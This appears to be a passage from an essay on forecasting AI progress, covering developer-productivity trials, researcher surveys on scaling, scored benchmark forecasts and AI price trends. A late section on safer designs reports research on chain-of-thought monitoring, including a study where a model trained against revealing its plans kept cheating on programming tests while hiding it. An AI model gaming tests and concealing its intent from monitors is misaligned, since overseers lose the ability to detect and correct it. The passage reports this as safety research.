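The reviewers' comments help explain the errors. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they saw the results, they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas had seemed exciting partly because they included large studies with human judges. To save time and money, the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring in six ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

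### Forecasting the effect of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that tested forecasts of how long programming tasks take with and without AI tools. Sixteen developers were recruited to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before the draw, the developers predicted how long the task would take with and without AI. Economists and machine-learning experts, who received a detailed description of the trial, predicted AI's overall effect on completion time.

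| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, beforehand | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The machine-learning experts had expected a task that took 100 minutes without AI to take 62 minutes with it, but it took about 119. On average, all three groups wrongly predicted that working with AI would be faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the forecasts.

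The developers were much better at comparing tasks. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. Years of work on the same project had taught them which tasks take long. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, which may explain why the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

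Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programmers in general. These developers knew their projects unusually well, so the tools had less to add, and the projects were large and had strict standards. The study also used AI tools from early 2025.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues consider its data unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of those who benefit most from it. Lower pay may also have changed who joined, and the time records are doubtful for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

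Subject to those warnings, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did save time.

The newer estimates suggest that the faster way of working may have changed within a year. They don't make the original forecasts right, because those were about tools from the first half of 2025. But someone who had said only that "AI makes programmers faster" could now claim to have been right. Asking users won't settle whether the tools speed up work, because people find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, as METR (2026) cautions in a separate survey on the effects of AI tools.

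### Choosing experiments and learning from them

In their own work, researchers can run a small experiment and change direction based on the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 24 human experts and 20 language models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer did the coding for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised computer chip.

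The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The size of the model's lead is uncertain because only a few people tried each task and the model refused one of the eight. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions in advance, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the tasks are.

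This comparison doesn't measure how well people predict which experiment will work. The researchers chose tasks because an expert could make good progress on them, and they didn't compare the experts' choices with random ones. An expert who predicts poorly can still do well by running quick experiments and dropping the ideas that fail. Parallel development gives the same advantage to an owner who can't predict which approach will win.

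### Why engineering choices are different

In the tests with pairs of ideas, the two ideas often perform about equally well. A method that wins narrowly on two of three benchmarks counts as the better one, and even a good forecaster will often miss such a small difference. If the typical error in comparing two methods is four times the real gap, the ranking formula gives only a 60% chance of picking the better one. At Panama, the estimated construction cost of the sea-level canal was about 1.8 times that of the lock canal. Experts who do no better than guessing on close pairs of AI methods may still recognise a gap that large.

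Engineers also have more information and time. The 1905 board had surveys, drawings and four months, while the AI researchers had a short description and about nine minutes. More time might have improved the researchers' forecasts, but nobody tested this by giving a second group several days.

The AI researchers received $50 for a whole set of answers, so they had little reason to try harder. METR did reward accuracy in its first trial, but most outside experts could earn no more than $50. They predicted the ratio of working times with and without AI, and their payment fell with the square of their error, so an error of 0.1 cost them only 50 cents. But the forecasters in these tests gained nothing from making one option look better. People who estimate the cost of a canal or a reactor may want the contract, so their forecasts can be both better informed and more biased.

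AI research produces results quickly, so thousands of finished comparisons are available to train a forecasting model. No dataset of that size compares rival tunnels and bridges that were all built and priced, so the fine-tuned models' success will be hard to repeat for large projects. It may be just as hard to repeat for a choice between broad routes to advanced AI, because few such comparisons have been finished.

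## Forecasts of which path AI development will take

Researchers can compare two AI methods in a few weeks, but it may take decades to learn which AI development path works best. A path is a broad way of building advanced AI, such as training ever larger language models, building systems that learn how the physical world behaves, or simulating a human brain.

People who call one path better may mean that it will reach some level of ability before the others, reach it for less money, or do less harm. The first path to succeed could also be the most dangerous, and a cheap path could stop short of the ability people wanted. Most recorded forecasts are about ability, so far fewer forecasts about cost and safety can be scored.

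### Neural networks and expert systems

For decades AI researchers followed two main paths. Some wrote knowledge into programs as explicit rules and facts. Others trained artificial neural networks, which adjust the strengths of many simple connections until they give the right answers.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network, and newspapers reported that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not compute some simple functions. They also judged, by intuition, that adding layers would be fruitless.

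By the 1980s the favoured approach was the rule-based expert system, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Companies bought many expert systems, and in 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build computers for logical reasoning. Expert systems were expensive to maintain, and the Japanese programme fell short of its most ambitious goals. In 2012 a neural network with many layers won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks have dominated AI research since.

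Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but their guess about deeper networks was wrong. Someone scoring that guess in 1985 would probably have marked it right, because computers were still too slow and datasets too small for deep networks to do well. Rosenblatt's supporters backed the approach that eventually succeeded, but expected results about half a century too early.

Rule-based methods have not been replaced everywhere. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, notes that formal reasoning programs still do important work, such as checking that computer chips and software behave correctly. A forecast that one approach will beat another therefore has to specify the task as well as the date.

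### Surveys about scaling

The current dispute is about scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that performance on various tasks improves predictably with scale, but that continued gains require exponentially more resources.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

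| Statement | Agreed | Respondents' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
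| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on specific results from linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 12 to 19 points too low |

The second and third answers look wrong because language models have since become very good at many tasks without explicit linguistic structure, but they are hard to score because one important problem would be enough to make each statement true. The first statement is just as hard to score, because it allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century. Only the forecast for 2030 has a near deadline, and people may still disagree about what counts as drawing on linguistics.

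The respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points, the largest such error in the survey. A researcher who says that "most experts" expect scaling to succeed, or to fail, may be wrong about what colleagues think. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

The AAAI panel's survey for its 2025 report received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

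The survey question was about current AI approaches in general, but that headline is only about language models. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. For example, only a little over 55% of respondents answered AAAI's questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8%, or about a third of the whole sample, thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

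Doubting one path is also different from predicting that another will do better. Someone can think scaling has only a 20% chance of producing AGI and still consider it the most promising path, if they give every alternative a 5% chance. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the respondents would have ranked the paths.

Most surveys have asked when advanced AI will arrive, not how. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) traces such polls back to at least 1973, when Donald Michie published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. The answers have been unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the same year from a 2022 survey, but 2047 from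 one in 2023. In the 2023 survey, the median date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating all labour or about machines that can do people's tasks.

### LeCun and the case for scaling

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of the language-model path. He helped invent the neural networks that computers use to recognise images and shared the 2018 Turing Award, so he has already backed one unfashionable path that succeeded. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own start-up, AMI. These models learn how their surroundings behave and predict what an action would do.

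In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from such systems. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

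In November LeCun supported his case with arithmetic, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. He concludes that a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

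The calculation shows that text is a small source of data, but not that vision is necessary. Much of what a child sees each second repeats the second before, so the useful information is far less than 115 terabytes. People born blind also develop normal intelligence. Developers already train many leading models on images and sound as well as text, so LeCun could be right about text alone and still be wrong about the successors of today's language models.

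People who expect scaling to be enough rely mainly on the trend in capabilities. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as saying that how fast capabilities are increasing suggests "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". They can also point to failed predictions of a limit. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that rapid progress looks sustainable because new approaches have overcome apparent limits to scaling, although reliability remains a problem.

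But if new approaches were needed, it is unclear which side that supports. John D. Cook recalls on his blog that when GPT-4 came out, some people felt that something more was necessary. Since then, developers have added reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and have taught models to use software tools. People who count these additions as part of scaling can say that scaling worked, while those who count them as new methods can say that the sceptics were right. The two sides may never settle the dispute unless they agree beforehand on what "current approaches" includes.

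Both sides also have a stake in the answer, because LeCun needs investors for world models and the heads of the large AI companies need them for bigger language models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less committed to one answer, and says half of his organisation's effort goes into scaling.

### Forecasts that have been scored

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened.

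| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the people with the best forecasting records were further off. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent tests.

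The institute's newer panel, which includes leading AI scientists, economists and industry staff, has made similar errors. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. The forecast was still too low, but the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

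Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The forecast is not due until then, and the experts were divided, with nearly a quarter expecting at least 90%.

In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

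Not every group of forecasters has been too cautious. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a public survey in which more than 400 people made forecasts for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. They were forecasting at most a year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three years ahead. They were also volunteers whose median date for human-level AI was 2030, so they probably expected faster progress than most experts did. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

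These results count in favour of the language-model path, because language models produced most of them, sooner than experts expected. They don't show that this path is ahead of its rivals in general, since nobody entered a comparable world model in the same tests. The next table gives the status of the main forecasts at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Year made | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | Resolved, mostly too low |
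| 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | 2025 | Too low |
| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 2025 | Due in 2030 |
| A top system in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 2022 | Due in 2030 |
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | 2025 | No deadline |
| Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI | 2026 | No deadline |
| The next breakthrough will come from world models | 2026 | No deadline or agreed test |

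The most confident forecasts about AI's path are mostly hard to score, because they either say something will never happen, which can be disproved but never confirmed, or have no agreed definition of success. Optimists sometimes give dates. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* contrasts LeCun's view with that of Meta's AI chief, who had said days earlier that AI would surpass human intelligence in a little over a year. That claim can be scored fairly soon if people agree on what surpassing human intelligence means.

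Readers can misunderstand the answers to even careful questions. Murphy and colleagues reported that their average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic quoted in *Introducing LEAP* noticed that respondents had predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer.

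### The price of a fixed ability

Some forecasts of what AI will be able to do are also forecasts of what it will cost. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel to count AI as general only if running it cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

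Economists of AI usually track cost by recording the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. In *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling tenfold each year. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

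Over two years, an annual price decline by a factor of 10 makes the same performance 100 times cheaper, while a factor of 50 makes it 2,500 times cheaper and a factor of 900 makes it 810,000 times cheaper. Extrapolating the highest rate would be reckless, because the fastest declines were measured over short, recent periods. A small, cheap model may also match an older model's score on one benchmark without matching its other abilities, so the price of the older model's full range of abilities may have fallen less.

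All these prices are per token, and a buyer usually wants a finished task. If someone can tell when an attempt has failed and simply tries again,

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success.

Suppose an older model costs €10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a completed task costs €0.040 on average. A newer reasoning model costs €2 per million tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, but it uses 20,000 tokens per attempt because it writes out its reasoning, so a completed task costs €0.044. The cost per task has risen by 11% even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

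The ranking changes again if a person has to check each attempt. If each check costs €1, a completed task costs €2.04 with the older model and €1.16 with the newer one. Most of the cost is the checker's time, so the newer model is cheaper because it is more reliable, even though it uses far more tokens. A forecast that AI will become cheaper therefore needs to specify the task, the required reliability and who pays for checking.

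None of these estimates compares one path with another. Language models have several years of prices, while world models, brain emulations and most other rivals have no commercial price history. Experience curves likewise lack data for any technology that nobody has yet produced in quantity. An analyst who compares the steep price trend of language models with a developer's estimate for a new architecture is comparing recorded prices with an untested prediction.

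### Claims about safer kinds of AI

Several groups of researchers argue that one kind of AI system would be safer than another. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, people or other programs can read it and catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. By this argument, current reasoning models are safer in this respect than designs that reason in long lists of numbers nobody can read.

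Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually determined its answer, and training can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it planned to cheat on programming tests. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In 2026 developers generally said that written reasoning was still useful for monitoring but incomplete, and that its usefulness would probably depend on how they train future models.

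Researchers can test this claim now by giving a model an opportunity to cheat and comparing how often a monitor detects the cheating when it has access to the model's reasoning and when it has access only to the actions. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether the advantage of access to the reasoning is shrinking, but not whether a more capable model could recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere.

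A second proposal is to avoid building agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

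The main doubt about a Scientist AI is whether it would stay non-agentic in use. Someone could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action and repeat, which would turn it into part of an agent. It might also be less useful than agents and lose out to them commercially, however safe it was. A fair test would require a Scientist AI about as capable as a leading agent. Researchers could then check whether its answers remained accurate when a false answer would influence what people did next, and how many harmful actions it blocked that other monitors missed.

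The third comparison is much older. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI built from scratch with whole brain emulation, which would scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. He gave three possible safety advantages of emulation. People might understand its abilities better because they already know how humans perform, it might inherit human motives, and the change from human-level to much greater intelligence might be slower.

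Bostrom also gave reasons to doubt that promoting emulation would make the world safer. Research on copying brains might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person's motives, which he considered more dangerous than either emulation or AI built from scratch. Even successful emulations might later build AI from scratch, so people would face the risks of two transitions. He was therefore considering the risks of trying to build emulations as well as the safety of finished ones. An early test of whether emulation works would be to emulate a small animal and see whether the simulation behaves like the original in situations its builders had not used to adjust it. This would reveal little about a human emulation's motives.

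No one has a forecasting record that would help choose between these claims. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of humanity's long-term risks. Trusting the forecasters with the best recent scores would therefore not favour either side of the argument about danger.

### Does the engineering record apply?

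One reason to apply the engineering record to AI is that some of the proposed approaches are new. Weapons, chemical plants and rockets exceeded their estimates by more when they depended on unproven technology, and estimates for things nobody had built were weak evidence. Nobody has yet built Scientist AI, a brain emulation or a world model that matches human understanding. Language models are the familiar design, so developers' claims for the rival approaches deserve more skepticism, as do claims about language models far beyond those that exist.

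However, AI experts have erred in the opposite direction from engineers. The weapons and plants turned out worse than engineers estimated, while AI benchmark scores turned out better than forecast. Lowering the 2022 forecasts on the assumption that new technology disappoints would have made them even less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the same tournament participants who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. Experts on the subject expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Part of the explanation is that hydrogen and carbon-capture plants are mostly large one-off construction projects, while AI developers, like makers of solar panels, repeat smaller pieces of work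 quickly and can copy every improvement.

Advanced AI has features of both mass production and large projects. Factories make chips in huge numbers, but each data centre is a construction project with its own power supply and permits, and a single training run can be too expensive to repeat. If the next gains depend on ever larger runs, developers will have fewer attempts to learn from, and their forecasts may start to go wrong as forecasts for reactors do.

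A forecast about an AI benchmark may resolve within months instead of decades, which should help forecasters learn. But this feedback doesn't help much with predicting which path AI development will take. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts cannot have a track record on predicting AGI.

The problem of incentives in weapons pricing seems to apply only partly to AI forecasts. Heads of AI companies want investment, much as contractors who priced weapons wanted the contract. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much slower progress than these company heads, which fits the suspicion that company forecasts are partly salesmanship. But they found no systematic difference between panel members from industry and those from universities or policy organisations. The optimists are also hard to dismiss given the results so far,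 because the more cautious experts were the ones who underestimated benchmark scores.

Different companies can develop language models and world models at the same time, so people may eventually see how both turn out. That isn't possible when a country builds one canal and leaves the alternative unbuilt. Comparing the two AI paths will still be unfair if one receives far more money. Silicon solar panels stayed ahead partly because their makers had more revenue to spend on improvements, and a neglected AI path could likewise fail for lack of computing power.

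Developers may also combine the paths. Engineers on the Manhattan Project combined three competing processes to enrich uranium, and AI developers could combine a language model with a world model and a program for logical reasoning. No single path would then win, and forecasts that ranked the paths would be as hard to score as those about "scaling".

The engineering record seems most relevant to AI when it comes to rare accidents. An AI developer can't observe the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, just as a dam's owner can't observe a risk of 1 in 10,000. But AI systems can be tested many more times. If a model completes a million varied tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, which is far stronger evidence than anyone can get for a rocket or reactor.

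That figure holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both. Developers also replace models often, and much of the evidence about one version does not apply to the next. Even a very low failure rate may be too high, because 3 failures per million tasks would mean 3,000 failures a day if the model did a billion tasks a day. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so many of those failures could happen at once. Developing several paths would avoid dependence on one model's flaws, but each additional path adds another chance of a serious accident.
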